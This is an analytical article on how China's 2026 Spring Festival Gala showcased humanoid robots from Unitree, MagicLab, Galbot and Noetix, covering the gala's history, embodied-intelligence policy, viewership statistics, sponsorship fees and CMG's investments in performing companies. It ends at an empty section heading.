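# The 2026 Spring Festival Gala as a Showcase for China's Embodied-Intelligence Ambitions

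## The gala, its broadcaster and the robots that appeared before 2026

The Spring Festival Gala, which Chinese viewers call Chunwan, is a variety show that Chinese state television broadcasts live every Lunar New Year's Eve. It first aired in February 1983 and now fills more than four hours with music, dance, opera, martial arts and comedy, according to Sixth Tone's *China's Robot Makers Pay Millions for Spring Festival Gala Stage* (2026). On 16 February 2026, the broadcaster, China Media Group (CMG), gave some of the most prominent slots to humanoid robots from four Chinese start-ups: Unitree, MagicLab, Galbot and Noetix. By then, the Chinese government had made such robots an economic priority under the name "embodied intelligence".

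The gala began as low-budget entertainment. In 1983 the director, Huang Yihe, had a 600-square-metre studio with room for 60 staff and 200 guests, and viewers requested songs by calling four telephones. Li Guyi's "Hometown Love" was still officially banned, but the minister responsible for television was in the audience and let her sing it.

The gala took on its political role later, once most of the country was watching. *New Year's Gala Celebrates Tech and International Outlook* (2025), from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, describes the modern gala as the Communist Party's yearly message to the public, which celebrates the past year and lists priorities for the next. It argues that under Xi Jinping the gala has shifted from sketches and comic dialogues towards song and dance, which carry less political risk. The 2025 show went through five rehearsals from early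 January, with heavy scrutiny for political as well as technical faults. Any robot act that airs has presumably passed the same checks as the other acts.

### Who controls the broadcaster

CMG was created in March 2018, when the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) Central Committee's *Plan for Deepening the Reform of Party and State Agencies* (2018) merged China Central Television (CCTV) with the two national radio networks. It is formally a public institution directly under the State Council, China's cabinet, and works under the leadership of the CCP's Central Propaganda Department (also called the Publicity Department in English). CMG's first listed duty is to spread the Party's theories and policies, and another is "properly telling the story of China". Its president, Shen Haixiong, is also a deputy head of the propaganda department.

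The merger was also aimed at audiences abroad. Hong Bing, a journalism scholar at Fudan University, told Sixth Tone that it confirmed overseas publicity as a national strategy (*China's Revamp of Broadcasting Systems Pushes Soft Power, Hard*, 2018). CMG's channel for those audiences is CGTN. Much of the English-language information about the gala comes from CGTN and is therefore the broadcaster's account of its own programme.

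### Who watches, and how CMG counts them

Three generations of a family often have the gala on while they make dumplings and eat. Because the robot dances come between songs and sketches, they reach viewers, such as grandparents, who would never open an article about robot motors. *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?* (Liu, 2026), written for a Fudan University institute, calls the robots' 2026 appearance a "strategic public event" that brought embodied intelligence to public attention.

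The size of that audience depends on what one counts. The main figures all come from CMG or state outlets: CGTN (2026) and China Daily's *2026 Spring Festival Gala amass record 13.5b new media views* (2026) for the 2026 gala, CGTN's *CMG's 2025 Spring Festival Gala breaks records with 16.8 bln global views* (2025) for the 2025 gala, and Xinhua's *Spring Festival TV gala audience, viewership hit record highs* for the 2024 gala.

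| Gala | Figure | What it counts | Counted until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 679 million | People who watched the live broadcast | Midnight | Xinhua |
| 2025 | 16.8 billion | Views on all media platforms | Not stated | CGTN |
| 2026 | 677 million | People across all platforms | Midnight | China Daily |
| 2026 | 13.5 billion | Views on new media only | Midnight | China Daily |
| 2026 | 16.2 billion | Live and on-demand views on domestic new media | Next morning | CGTN |
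| 2026 | 23.1 billion | Views on all domestic media | 8 a.m. next morning | CGTN |
| 2026 | 79.29 per cent | Share of live television viewing | Live broadcast | CGTN |

The last row gives the gala's share of all live television viewing in China, which was 79.29 per cent, the highest level in 13 years. This share excludes people whose televisions were off. An older measure, the rating, counts viewers as a percentage of everyone with a television, including those whose sets were off. The gala's rating was between about 31 and 38 per cent from 2001 to 2014. The 677 million in the table are a little under half the population, so a 79 per cent share does not mean that four in five Chinese people watched.

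The figures in billions count views, and one person can produce many by rejoining a livestream and replaying clips. The 2026 total is more than sixteen views per person in China. CGTN does not state a minimum viewing time for a view, and the Jamestown Foundation called the 2025 total "barely believable".

The gala's 16.8 billion views in 2025 are best compared with 23.1 billion in 2026. CGTN reported growth of 37.3 per cent in that total, which is consistent with a 2025 base of 16.8 billion, although the 2025 headline called the views "global" and the 2026 article called them "domestic". The 2025 figure covers television, digital platforms and social media, according to ANTARA (2025), Indonesia's national news agency. A lower 2026 figure of 13.5 billion excludes television and counts views only up to midnight on the night of the gala, so it does not show that the audience shrank by a fifth.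 For new media alone, CGTN reported growth of 49 per cent to 16.2 billion, which implies roughly 10.9 billion the year before.

The number of people counted hardly changed between 2024 and 2026. The two counts may not cover quite the same platforms, but they suggest that much of the growth in views came from a similar number of people clicking more often. CGTN also reported that an average of 325 million people were watching or listening in any given minute, with a peak above 400 million. This is probably the most useful figure for a single act of a few minutes. According to CGTN, AI and humanoid robots drew 20.99 per cent of "total attention" to the 2026 gala, a 5.4-fold increase on 2025, but it did not explain how CMG measures attention.

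### What "embodied intelligence" means

Embodied intelligence, also translated as "embodied AI", is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body such as a robot. Picking up shards of glass, which a Galbot robot did for the 2026 gala, illustrates what this involves. Shards vary in shape and in the angle at which they lie, so a robot working unaided has to find each piece with its cameras, choose where and how hard to grip it, and correct the movement if the piece slips. Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) lists this task alongside cracking walnuts and folding clothes. It credits the Galbot machine with "autonomous decision-making", though viewers cannot tell from a broadcast whether the robot had that ability.

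A chatbot can explain how to clear up broken glass but cannot do it, because it takes in text or pictures and produces only text. Its errors are also limited to text. A conventional fixed factory arm can handle objects, but it repeats one programmed path thousands of times and relies on the production line to deliver every part to the same spot. If someone moves a part ten centimetres to the left, the gripper misses it.

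A dancing humanoid falls somewhere between the chatbot and the factory arm. Unlike the chatbot, it has to sense its own tilt and keep correcting its balance. But people set its steps in advance, much as they set the arm's path. Most of the robots that have appeared at the gala have been dancers, so the show has mostly displayed balance and much less of the decision-making that embodied intelligence also involves.

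### From bicycles to robotic oxen

For decades, viewers saw Chinese industry at the gala through its advertisers, which according to Xinhua sold first bicycles and liquor, then home appliances, and later internet services. Robots joined the show itself in 2016, when 540 of them danced behind the singer Sun Nan. They were Alpha 1S robots, toy-sized humanoids made for family entertainment by the Shenzhen company UBTech. Each was 398 millimetres tall and weighed about 1.5 kilograms, according to Swatman's Guinness World Records article, *Watch 540 robots perform flawless record-breaking dance routine for Chinese TV show*. A team of 24 technicians set the robots up. The song celebrated China's technological achievements, and at the end drones dropped glitter over the dancers.

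Accounts of that night disagree on the number of drones and the city. Swatman counted 26 drones and placed the act in Shenzhen. Robohub's *540 little robots and 29 drones celebrate Chinese New Year* (2016) and CIO's *Watch hundreds of robots and drones in an amazing choreographed dance* (2016) both give 29, and the CIO article describes the Guangzhou skyline behind the robots. Guangzhou is more likely, since it was one of the gala's outside venues that year.

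UBTech returned to the gala with 24 robot dogs in 2018, and in 2019 six of its Walker humanoids danced with people for two minutes. The Walker was much bigger than the Alpha, at almost five feet tall and 170 pounds (77 kilograms), according to the South China Morning Post's *The world's most watched TV show had dancing robots*.

Two companies supplied robotic oxen for the 2021 gala, which marked the Year of the Ox. Unitree, a Hangzhou company that then specialised in four-legged robots, made its first gala appearance with one called Benben (TechNode, 2026). UBTech supplied four, which People's Daily's *Ubtech unveils 4-legged ox robots at world's most watched TV show* (2021) describes as 83 centimetres tall and weighing 60 kilograms, with 16 joints each, and able to dance, climb stairs and cross rough ground.

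CMG's own account of this history, published by CGTN (2026), is shorter. It divides the history into three eras, which begin with UBTech's small robots in 2016, Unitree's ox in 2021 and Unitree's humanoids in 2025. It omits the Walkers and UBTech's oxen. A reader could easily think that large humanoids first danced with people at the gala in 2025, although UBTech's had done so in 2019.

The 2025 gala also featured technology other than robots. A member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences gave two children a model of Chang'e 6, the spacecraft that brought back the first rock samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. A choir then sang from the part of Sichuan where China launched the first four Chang'e craft. A song for foreign tourists praised high-speed trains and drone deliveries. The Jamestown Foundation connects these segments and the robots with Xi's stated aim of seizing the "commanding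 heights" of a new technological revolution.

### Yang BOT

The robot act on 28 January 2025 was called Yang BOT, a pun on yangge, a festive folk dance from north-eastern China. TechNode's *Unitree Robotics humanoid robots steal the show at 2025 CCTV Spring Festival* (2025) reported that the film director Zhang Yimou staged it with Unitree and the Xinjiang Arts Institute. Sixteen of Unitree's H1 humanoids, in floral vests, danced with 16 people and sent red handkerchiefs spinning into the air. CGTN's *China's humanoid robots dance at Spring Festival Gala* (2025) called the performance a "stunning display".

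Unitree designed a device for the handkerchief trick. A company marketing representative told CGTN (2025) that each robotic arm ended in two motors. One spun the handkerchief at high speed, and the other let the robot throw it out and retract it. The robot didn't have to catch the handkerchief with fingers, and the word "retracted" suggests that the cloth may never have detached from the machine.

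The dance took three months of what CGTN called "rehearsal". People designed the movements to suit the choreography, and Unitree used AI training to teach the robots to perform them. On stage, the robots found their places using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Software compared those distances with a map to calculate each robot's position, so 16 robots, each 1.8 metres tall and weighing 47 kilograms, could hold a formation among human dancers.

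Unitree said its robots could "understand" music and adjust to it in real time, according to press reports collected in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's humanoid robots steal the show at the Spring Festival Gala*. The company also called the act the first large-scale humanoid performance to be "fully AI-driven and fully automated". The claim about music is hard to take at face value, because when people have set the steps months ahead, a robot only has to keep time with a track its makers already know. CGTN wrote a year later that the robots had moved cautiously and had needed human help just to leave the stage, so Unitree may have meant that only the dance was fully automated.

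The 2025 robots could walk, twist at the waist, kick, keep formation and operate a handkerchief machine in time with human partners. They could not leave the stage by themselves, and nothing in the reports suggests that they had to respond to anything unplanned during the act. The 2026 gala added flips, springboards and weapons.

By then Chinese state media had become much harder on Yang BOT. Xinhua recalled the dancing as "somewhat stiff", and *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活* (Chen, Yang and Ma, 2026), a Global Times article, used the word 颤颤巍巍 (tottering). A look back on Shenzhen Government Online called it "slightly awkward but undeniably charming". CGTN went furthest, writing that the industry had moved on from pre-programmed "puppets" to autonomous machines, which is hard to reconcile with Unitree's 2025 claims about its dancers. The Spanish newspaper El Español, cited in Newsgd's *Chinese humanoid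 robots gallop towards consumer market* (2026), also found the 2025 robots stiff and mechanical. The criticism is probably fair, but it also suited broadcasters and companies that wanted the next show to look like a big advance.

Yang BOT is also a problematic baseline because El Español was comparing the H1 with a different Unitree model, the G1, which stands about 1.3 metres tall and weighs around 35 kilograms. CGTN is inconsistent about the model, calling the 2025 dancers H1s in one paragraph and G1s in another. A shorter, lighter robot has a shorter distance to fall and less weight to get off the ground, so some of the improvement viewers saw between the two galas may have come from the switch to a smaller body.

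## How embodied intelligence became a state priority

By the time Yang BOT went on air in January 2025, the Chinese government had been promoting humanoid robots for more than a year. In early November 2023, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) published a policy titled *Guiding Opinions on the Innovation and Development of Humanoid Robots*. In it, the ministry predicted that humanoids would be the next disruptive product after computers, smartphones and electric vehicles.

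The ministry's targets for 2025 were batch production of humanoids by Chinese companies, two or three Chinese companies with global influence, and two or three industrial clusters. Its targets for 2027 were a secure supply chain and an industry that was advanced by world standards.

MIIT divided the technology into a "brain", a "cerebellum" and "limbs". The brain is the AI model that perceives the surroundings and decides what to do. Yang BOT mostly displayed the cerebellum, the software that controls movement.

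The ministry encouraged local governments to write their own measures and wanted state-backed industrial funds to draw in private investors. It also wanted leading companies to raise money on the stock market and called for humanoid-robot contests and exhibitions. It announced no budget. CGTN acknowledged at the time that China lagged in basic components and operating systems.

### From one ministry to the Five-Year Plan

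The 2023 policy dealt only with humanoids and did not use the term "embodied intelligence". That term first appeared in the Government Work Report, the premier's annual address to the national legislature, in March 2025. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study by the German research institute MERICS, treats its inclusion as a sign of the technology's strategic importance to the Party. The term covers wheeled machines and robot dogs as well as humanoids.

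A few weeks earlier, and within a month of Yang BOT, Xi Jinping had held a symposium with technology entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, sat in the front row, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune China (2025). Officials and investors in China pay close attention to whom Xi meets, though a seat at a meeting brings no money or orders.

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) told every province and ministry to spread AI through the economy under the AI Plus programme. It wanted the penetration rate of "smart terminal devices" and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Smart terminals include robots, but also phones, computers, cars, home devices and wearables, so China could probably get most of the way to these targets without selling any humanoid robots.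 Robot makers had more to gain from the State Council's instructions on finance, which called for more fiscal support, long-term investment and government purchasing for AI but did not specify an amount.

The Party took the next step. Every five years the Central Committee settles the priorities for the coming Five-Year Plan, the State Council turns them into a detailed outline, and the legislature adopts it. The CPC Central Committee's *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), adopted on 23 October, named six future industries as new drivers of growth:

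- quantum technology
- biomanufacturing
- hydrogen and nuclear fusion power
- brain-computer interfaces
- embodied AI
- 6G mobile communications

The Central Committee asked for mechanisms to increase funding for these industries and share the risks of investing in them. Such support matters for a robot start-up, which may spend years on research before it has a product that factories want.

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, goes into more detail. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has a separate entry for embodied intelligence in a list of new industries. The government promises to coordinate the building of robot training sites, develop models that combine the brain and the cerebellum, and work on core components. It also promises to speed up "the upgrading and commercialization of humanoid robots" and of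 machines in other forms. The October recommendations had not mentioned humanoids in their passage on future industries.

None of the plan's 20 main indicators counts robots, however. The plan sets a target for forest coverage, 25.8 per cent by 2030, but no comparable target for humanoids. The International Federation of Robotics interprets the plan as projecting commercialisation towards the end of the period. The federation does not expect humanoids to become general factory or household helpers in the near or medium term.

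Premier Li Qiang's *Report on the Work of the Government* (2026) set the tasks for the plan's first year. Li repeated the promise of funding and risk-sharing for embodied AI and said the government would make full use of a national venture capital fund. He also encouraged state-owned companies to take the lead in opening up "application scenarios", which are real workplaces where suppliers can try new technology. A state-owned factory or power station that agrees to a trial may help a robot maker as much as a grant would, since it provides a first customer and data from real work. Li gave no figure for embodied AI, although the report set aside 200 billion yuan for upgrading equipment across industry.

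### Funds and standards

The National Venture Capital Guidance Fund, which the government launched in December 2025, holds the largest sum connected with the policy. MERICS estimates that this fund and three regional funds will invest 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years. That averages 50 billion yuan a year, which robot companies will have to share with companies in other emerging technologies. It is unknown how much will go to humanoid makers.

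Work on standards has moved faster. The Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First National Standards for Humanoid Robots Approved for Development* (2025) reports that the authorities approved the drafting of these standards in April 2025. They cover perception, decision-making, motion control and task execution. In December 2025, MIIT set up a technical committee for humanoid and embodied-intelligence standards, according to *China Just Made Physical AI the Center of Its Economy* in the newsletter Six Degrees of Robotics. Common standards would let buyers compare robots on the same test, and a hand from one supplier might fit an arm from another. They would also give the government a way to keep weak products off the market.

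### How a central phrase becomes a local project

Much of the practical support comes from provinces and cities. Takayuki Ito, president of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), said in the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* that thousands of sectoral and regional plans must now align with the national outline. Local governments repeat the central government's priorities in their own work reports and action plans, then add targets, sites and subsidies.

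The AI Plus programme moved quickly from national to city policy. The State Council issued its opinions on the programme in August 2025, and a national plan for AI in manufacturing followed in January 2026. Shenzhen's industry bureau published a city version on 9 February, a week before the gala.

Dongguan, a manufacturing city in Guangdong province, offers an example with figures. In April 2025, about a month after embodied intelligence entered the national work report, the city's industry bureau issued *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）* (2025), a three-year action plan for intelligent robots. The bureau based it on a provincial plan for modern industry and a city policy on AI in manufacturing, and sent it to every township government and city department to carry out. By 2027 Dongguan wants:

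- more than 1,000 companies in its intelligent-robot cluster
- at least 120 specialised or market-leading companies among them
- more than 100 billion yuan in revenue from the cluster
- at least three industrial zones devoted to robots
- at least 50 published examples of robots in typical uses

These targets cover all intelligent robots. The plan's first task is to strengthen Dongguan's existing position in industrial robots, so makers of factory arms can help the city reach its goals just as makers of humanoids can. Local figures are often hard to interpret for this reason. A city can present a long-established machinery business as part of the newest national priority, which makes its totals for "robots" a poor guide to humanoids.

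In 2023 MIIT wanted two or three humanoid clusters in the whole country, while Dongguan alone planned at least three robot zones. Dongguan's zones are not only for humanoids, and the two documents may use "cluster" for areas of different sizes. But if dozens of cities make similar plans, the country will end up with many more robot parks and companies than the ministry intended.

Subsidies give companies another reason to enter the field. MERICS found that some provinces and cities pay up to 30 per cent of the cost of innovation projects in automation, or offer discounts to buyers of humanoids. One discount scheme is in E-Town, a development zone in Beijing. These discounts make early sales harder to interpret, because some customers may want the robot only at the reduced price.

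Local governments also pay for shared facilities. Large centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate training data for start-ups, which need recordings of robots handling objects to train the "brain". The Five-Year Plan's call for coordinated training sites suggests the central government does not want every city to build its own.

Cities sometimes act before the central government does. Beijing had a robotics action plan for 2023 to 2025 before MIIT published its guidance, according to CGTN. Within days of that guidance, Xinhua's *Beijing Establishes Humanoid Robot Innovation Center* (2023) reported that makers of robots, components and AI models had jointly founded a centre in E-Town, which they must have been preparing for some time. National policy gave such projects official backing and encouraged other cities to copy them.

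### Why the government wants these robots

Chinese officials and outside analysts give three main reasons for the policy: an ageing workforce, manufacturing productivity, and rivalry with the United States. The ageing workforce is the easiest reason to explain to the public, but it gets surprisingly little attention in the policy documents.

MIIT's 2023 guidance mentions companionship and nursing care as uses for humanoids, but does not mention an ageing population or a shortage of workers. The State Council's AI Plus opinions do call for AI in jobs with labour shortages and in elder care. The Five-Year Plan lists demographic change among the country's challenges, but its entry on embodied intelligence does not link the two.

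The weak job market also makes it hard to argue on demographic grounds that China needs robots now. Li Qiang told the legislature that people were finding it harder to get work, and set a target of more than 12 million new urban jobs for 2026. MERICS puts youth unemployment at around 17 per cent and says that nearly 300 million migrant workers, many without a safety net, could be especially vulnerable to automation. These figures do not rule out real labour shortages, since a country can have unemployed graduates and unfilled factory or care jobs at the same time.

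Humanoids could not yet fill the gap. The founder of UBTech, whose robots danced at earlier galas, has said that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. MERICS puts the average price of a humanoid at 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. It also cites an estimate from the brokerage Guotai Securities that humanoids become commercially viable at 160,000 yuan, or two years of a worker's wages.

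That estimate assumes one robot replaces one worker. If a robot does half as much, it saves 40,000 yuan a year, and a buyer needs 7.5 to 12.5 years to recover today's price. Night shifts would shorten that period, and repairs and supervision would lengthen it. China made about 12,800 humanoids in 2025, far too few to affect a labour force of hundreds of millions. The government has begun to raise the retirement age, which is a quicker way to keep more people in work.

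The demographic case therefore depends on how capable robots become in the 2030s. It may prove sound, since a workforce shrinks over decades and robots may improve much faster, but it does not explain why the government is in such a hurry.

Productivity explains more of the government's interest. Under the Five-Year Plan, the government expects output per worker to grow faster than the economy as a whole, and it wants to keep manufacturing's share of the economy from falling too far. Robots that can switch between tasks would help with both. But the IFR sees humanoids as more suitable for services, and points out that ordinary industrial robots are, for now, better at the fast, repetitive and precise work that fills most production lines. A government concerned only with factory output over the next few years would therefore probably buy more robot arms.

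Competition with other countries is the reason that best fits the timing. In 2023 MIIT called humanoids a "new high ground" of technological competition. In 2025 the Central Committee wrote that rivalry between major countries was "more intricate and intense than ever" and that China had to seize the initiative. Neither passage mentions the United States, but Chinese planners are worried about a dependence that is partly on an American company, Nvidia. According to MERICS, most major Chinese robot makers work with Nvidia's chips or software, and Washington could extend its export controls to chips used in robots.

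China also buys important parts from its other competitors. MERICS reports that one German and two Japanese companies supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots use for precise positioning. The Five-Year Plan's line on core components is meant to bring more of the supply chain into China, and a large domestic humanoid industry would give Chinese parts makers customers to learn from. The line sets no deadline of its own, so Six Degrees of Robotics goes too far in reading it as an instruction to end such dependence "on a defined timeline".

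Security is another motive. MIIT wanted humanoids that could guard important sites, and robots for rescue work and places with explosives. MERICS argues that companies may find it increasingly hard to avoid military and police customers, though many try.

### The warning about 150 companies

On 27 November 2025, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the government's main economic planning agency, warned about the industry's expansion, five weeks after the Central Committee had named embodied AI as a driver of growth. Li Chao, an NDRC spokeswoman, said that China had more than 150 humanoid-robot companies and that over half were start-ups or had come from other industries. She said the technology, business models and uses were still immature. The risks included a flood of very similar products and less room for research.

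State media and foreign agencies reported the same press conference differently. AFP's *China says humanoid robot buzz carries bubble risk* (2025) quoted spokeswoman Li Chao as saying that frontier industries always have to balance "speed" and "bubble". Xinhua's *China to promote sound, orderly development of embodied intelligence industry* (2025) did not use the word "bubble". Bloomberg's account, in Fortune's *China warns of bubble risks in booming humanoid robots arena* (2025), went somewhat further than Li, describing "remarkably similar robots from more than 150 companies". In Xinhua's version, she gave 150 as the number of companies and described similarity as a risk to guard against. China Daily presented the number of newcomers as good for innovation.

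AFP reported that Goldman Sachs had recently warned of overcapacity because companies were increasing production without actual orders. A company that builds a factory before it has customers will be under pressure to cut prices, and may cut research to pay for the lower prices. MERICS already sees a price war among humanoid makers that are burning through money.

Demand forecasts vary too widely to offer much help. Xinhua ended its article on the warning with a government think tank's forecast that the embodied-intelligence market would reach 400 billion yuan in 2030, while China Daily cited market research firms that expected more than 100 billion yuan by then. The two forecasts may define the industry differently, but an investor could use the higher one to justify building four times as much capacity.

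Officials treat the warning and the promotion as compatible. At the same press conference, Li Chao promised more policy support, faster work on core technologies and new infrastructure. The NDRC also planned industry standards and clearer rules for entering and leaving the market. In effect, the government wants the industry to keep growing, but with fewer companies making nearly the same robot. This is consistent with MIIT's original goal of two or three companies with global influence, which implied that most entrants would fail, merge or become suppliers. Investors seem to have understood the message this way, as shares in UBTech, an established company, rose by more than 4 per cent the next day.

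The harder problem is local incentives, which the central government does not fully control. It encouraged local governments to support robotics, and each would like a successful robot company within its own borders. In March 2026 Li Qiang promised to regulate local tax breaks and subsidies and to publish lists of what local governments may do to attract investment. He also promised action against "rat race competition", in which companies cut prices until nobody makes a profit. The Five-Year Plan adds an early-warning system for excess capacity. These measures apply to industry in general, and a city that has just promised to have 1,000 robot companies has little reason to start turning them away before other cities do.

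### The gala in the policy calendar

The two galas with humanoid robots came near the beginning and end of the planning process. The Central Committee began collecting opinions for the new plan on 22 January 2025, six days before Yang BOT, according to Xi in CGTN's *Explanation of the Recommendations of the Central Committee*. The robots returned on 16 February 2026, and Li Qiang presented the draft plan to the legislature 17 days later. The legislature adopted it on 12 March, according to Xinhua's *China's five-year blueprint set to fast-track tech adoption on factory floor* (2026).

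The Central Committee decided to include embodied intelligence in the plan almost four months before the 2026 gala, so the gala cannot have prompted that decision. The broadcast could still show the public what the phrase meant before it appeared in the news from the legislature. This sequence fits the Jamestown Foundation's description of the gala as a list of the Party's priorities for the coming year.

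The influence of the 2025 gala is harder to judge. The dance did not create the policy, because the ministry had set its targets for humanoids in 2023, although the work report mentioned embodied intelligence about five weeks after the broadcast. The dance is more likely to have affected investors and local officials, who could now point to a robot that had appeared on national television. Bloomberg credits the act, Yang BOT, with setting off the boom in humanoid research and investment. If the gala did have this effect, it also contributed to the crowding that the NDRC warned about ten months later. CMG still gave robots a larger part in the next show.

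## How robot companies got onto the stage

CMG gave robots a larger part in the 2026 gala and signed deals with the four companies that shared it. Media outlets reported prices from 60 million to more than 100 million yuan per act. Robot makers at earlier galas reportedly paid no direct fee, so 2026 was probably the first year that robot companies paid to perform.

### From vetting to broadcast

How a company applies is the least documented part of the process. Published accounts begin with the vetting, when CMG put the four companies through "invasive background checks", as Caixin reported in *China's Robot-Makers Rush to Clinch Spring Festival Gala Spotlight* (2026). CMG had good reason to be careful, because a supplier's hidden debts or political scandal could embarrass it, as could a robot falling onto a human performer on live television.

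Each company that passed received a partner title, and the four titles were all different:

- Unitree became a "robot partner", according to China Daily's *Unitree Robotics appointed 2026 Spring Festival Gala partner*.
- Galbot became the "large model embodied robot partner", a reference to the large AI models that direct its machines.
- Noetix became a "humanoid robot partner".
- MagicLab calls itself the gala's "Intelligent Robot Strategic Partner".

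The titles are a poor guide to how the companies differ. All four make humanoid robots, but only Noetix has the word "humanoid" in its title. The wording makes more sense as sponsorship, because each company can advertise a title that none of its rivals holds, and CMG can sell the same product category four times.

The robot partnerships became public only 18 to 24 days before the broadcast. MagicLab announced its own on 23 January, CCTV named Galbot two days later, and Noetix followed on 29 January, according to Caixin's *Robots Take the Stage at China's Spring Festival Gala* (2026). On the same timetable, the robot partners for the next gala, on 5 February 2027, would be announced in mid-January.

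Rehearsals probably began before the announcements, since rehearsals for the 2025 gala started in early January. Six days before the 2026 show, Caixin reported that a team from one of the four companies was working around the clock at the venue on adjustments and code changes, according to a staff member.

The work also took engineers away from their normal jobs, and none of the reported prices includes their time. Unitree, which had the most prominent act, employed only 184 research staff at the end of 2025.

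### What a place cost

No contract between CMG and a robot company is public, so every reported price is second-hand. Sixth Tone took its figures from unnamed domestic media. The South China Morning Post, as cited by Al Jazeera, reported deals worth about 100 million yuan. Caixin's figures appear in summaries that it labels "AI generated, for reference only". One of these, published with Caixin's *At China's Spring Festival Gala, Robotics Becomes Big Business* (2026), misdates the gala to 2024. The price could still be right, and Caixin's summaries from before and after the show agree on it, but their exact wording deserves some caution.

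| Reported price (yuan) | What it bought | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million to 100 million | A stage slot for humanoid robots | Sixth Tone |
| Over 100 million | A single robot act | Caixin, before the gala |
| Over 100 million per company | Exposure at the gala | Caixin, after the gala |
| About 100 million | A deal with the gala | South China Morning Post |
| 17 million to 44 million | Product placement | Sixth Tone |
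| 16.99 million to 59.99 million | An advertising package | Caixin |

The reports may disagree less than the table suggests. Sixth Tone's 17 million yuan and Caixin's 16.99 million are probably the same item on one price list. If so, both outlets were repeating CMG's asking price, and neither confirms the other. A company that paid the price Sixth Tone reported for an act and also bought an advertising package would have spent between 77 million and 160 million yuan. That could explain why Caixin's later summary says each company spent more than 100 million. None of these reports gives an exact sum for a named company.

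UBTech and Unitree paid no direct fee for their past appearances, according to Caixin, but CMG limited how they could use the gala in their marketing. UBTech, for example, could not call itself a "partner" or use the gala's trademark. The 2026 fee therefore probably covered both time on stage and the right to advertise the appearance.

Unitree's accounts are consistent with the report that it paid no such fee in 2025. In its draft prospectus (2026) for a listing on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, Unitree reported spending 60.5 million yuan on advertising and promotion in 2025, most of it on online advertising. A fee of 100 million yuan for Yang BOT would have exceeded that total.

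A fee of 100 million yuan would equal about 6 per cent of Unitree's 2025 revenue of about 1.7 billion yuan. It would also equal 69 per cent of the 145 million yuan the company spent on research and development that year.

For Noetix, the same fee of 100 million yuan would equal a third of the 300 million it raised in October 2025, or about a fifth of its funding once the nearly 200 million it raised in November is included. That money also has to cover salaries, parts and research until the next funding round. Noetix sells a small humanoid called Bumi for under 10,000 yuan, so it would have to sell more than 10,000 of them to take in 100 million yuan, before production costs. China's entire humanoid output in 2025 was close to that number.

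Noetix therefore took a much bigger risk than Unitree if it paid the full price in cash. The risk may have been worthwhile, since Noetix raised another 1 billion yuan within two weeks of the show, according to *Robotics Firms Get Funding Boost After Chinese New Year TV Gala* (Lv, 2026), though it could not have counted on that money when it signed.

### CMG as an investor

CMG also has a financial interest in two of the companies it put on stage. Its media convergence fund took part in Noetix's 300-million-yuan funding round in October 2025 and in Galbot's round of more than $300 million that December, according to Caixin. Noetix's title was announced about three months after the fund's investment in the company, and Galbot's only one or two months after.

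Caixin also reported that companies may have paid some of the fees in their own shares, which would suit a start-up that is short of cash. For illustration, Galbot's December funding round valued it at $3 billion, so a fee of 100 million yuan (about $14.5 million) would equal roughly 0.5% of the company. Caixin did not name any company that paid in shares.

Unitree probably paid in cash. CMG's fund does not appear under its own name among the shareholders in Unitree's prospectus, who include Meituan, Tencent and Sequoia China. Some of these shareholders are investment partnerships with their own backers, so the fund could still hold an indirect stake. But Unitree's cash flow from operations fell from 240 million yuan in the first quarter of 2025 to 34 million a year later, which the company attributed mainly to higher payments for goods and running costs.

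CMG's investments create a conflict of interest. It decides which companies appear at the gala and how much they pay, and its fund gains if an appearance raises the value of Noetix or Galbot. Its channels also cover gala companies as news. MagicLab's full-size humanoid, for example, made its debut on CCTV-13, the state broadcaster's news channel, in September 2025. A fee paid in shares would strengthen CMG's incentive to promote a company, because its income from the deal would depend on how well the company did afterwards.

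None of this proves that CMG favoured its own investments. Unitree and MagicLab also appeared, and there are no reports of CMG investing in either. The fund and the gala's producers may have picked the same promising companies for the same reasons. Settling the question would require knowing when CMG chose the line-up and whether the people choosing it knew about the fund's plans. Caixin's summaries contain no reply from CMG on the investments or the fees.

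CMG also runs a robot competition, and Unitree's G1 was the only model in the competition's humanoid fighting contest in May 2025.

### A contract that CMG did sign

A contract for a programme other than the gala shows how CMG sells its work, though the customer was a government office rather than a robot company. In summer 2026, an office of Shanghai's Xuhui district agreed to pay CMG 10 million yuan towards a show about AI, whose title translates roughly as "2026 China AI Ceremony". The contract (联合制作合同, 2026) is on the Shanghai government's procurement website.

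The show was a joint project of CMG, the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Shanghai government. According to the contract, its aims were to promote the AI Plus programme, present China's and Shanghai's achievements in AI, and help Xuhui become a national centre for the technology. The television version was to last 90 to 120 minutes.

The district had to pay half the money after signing and half after the broadcast, once both sides had checked the result. In return, it received a joint credit at the end of the programme and could post up to five clips of the footage, each no longer than five minutes, on its social media accounts for a year after the first broadcast. It had to keep CMG's logo on the clips and could not re-edit them.

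The district was paying for the programme, but CMG kept the final decision on what to broadcast. CMG could also spend the district's money under its own rules and bring in companies it owns to help with production.

Under the contract, both sides must keep the terms secret, with no time limit, unless the law or the authorities require disclosure. A similar clause in the gala deals would explain why the robot companies have not published their contracts, since private companies do not have to post advertising contracts on a procurement website. The limits on clips and logos also resemble the restrictions on earlier gala performers. In both cases, CMG treated the right to publicise an appearance as separate from the appearance.

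The price is harder to apply to the gala. Ten million yuan bought a share in a whole programme, while a robot company reportedly paid six to ten times as much, or more, for an act of a few minutes. The difference presumably reflects the gala's much larger audience, and CMG may also charge district governments less than companies.

### Why UBTech and AgiBot stayed away

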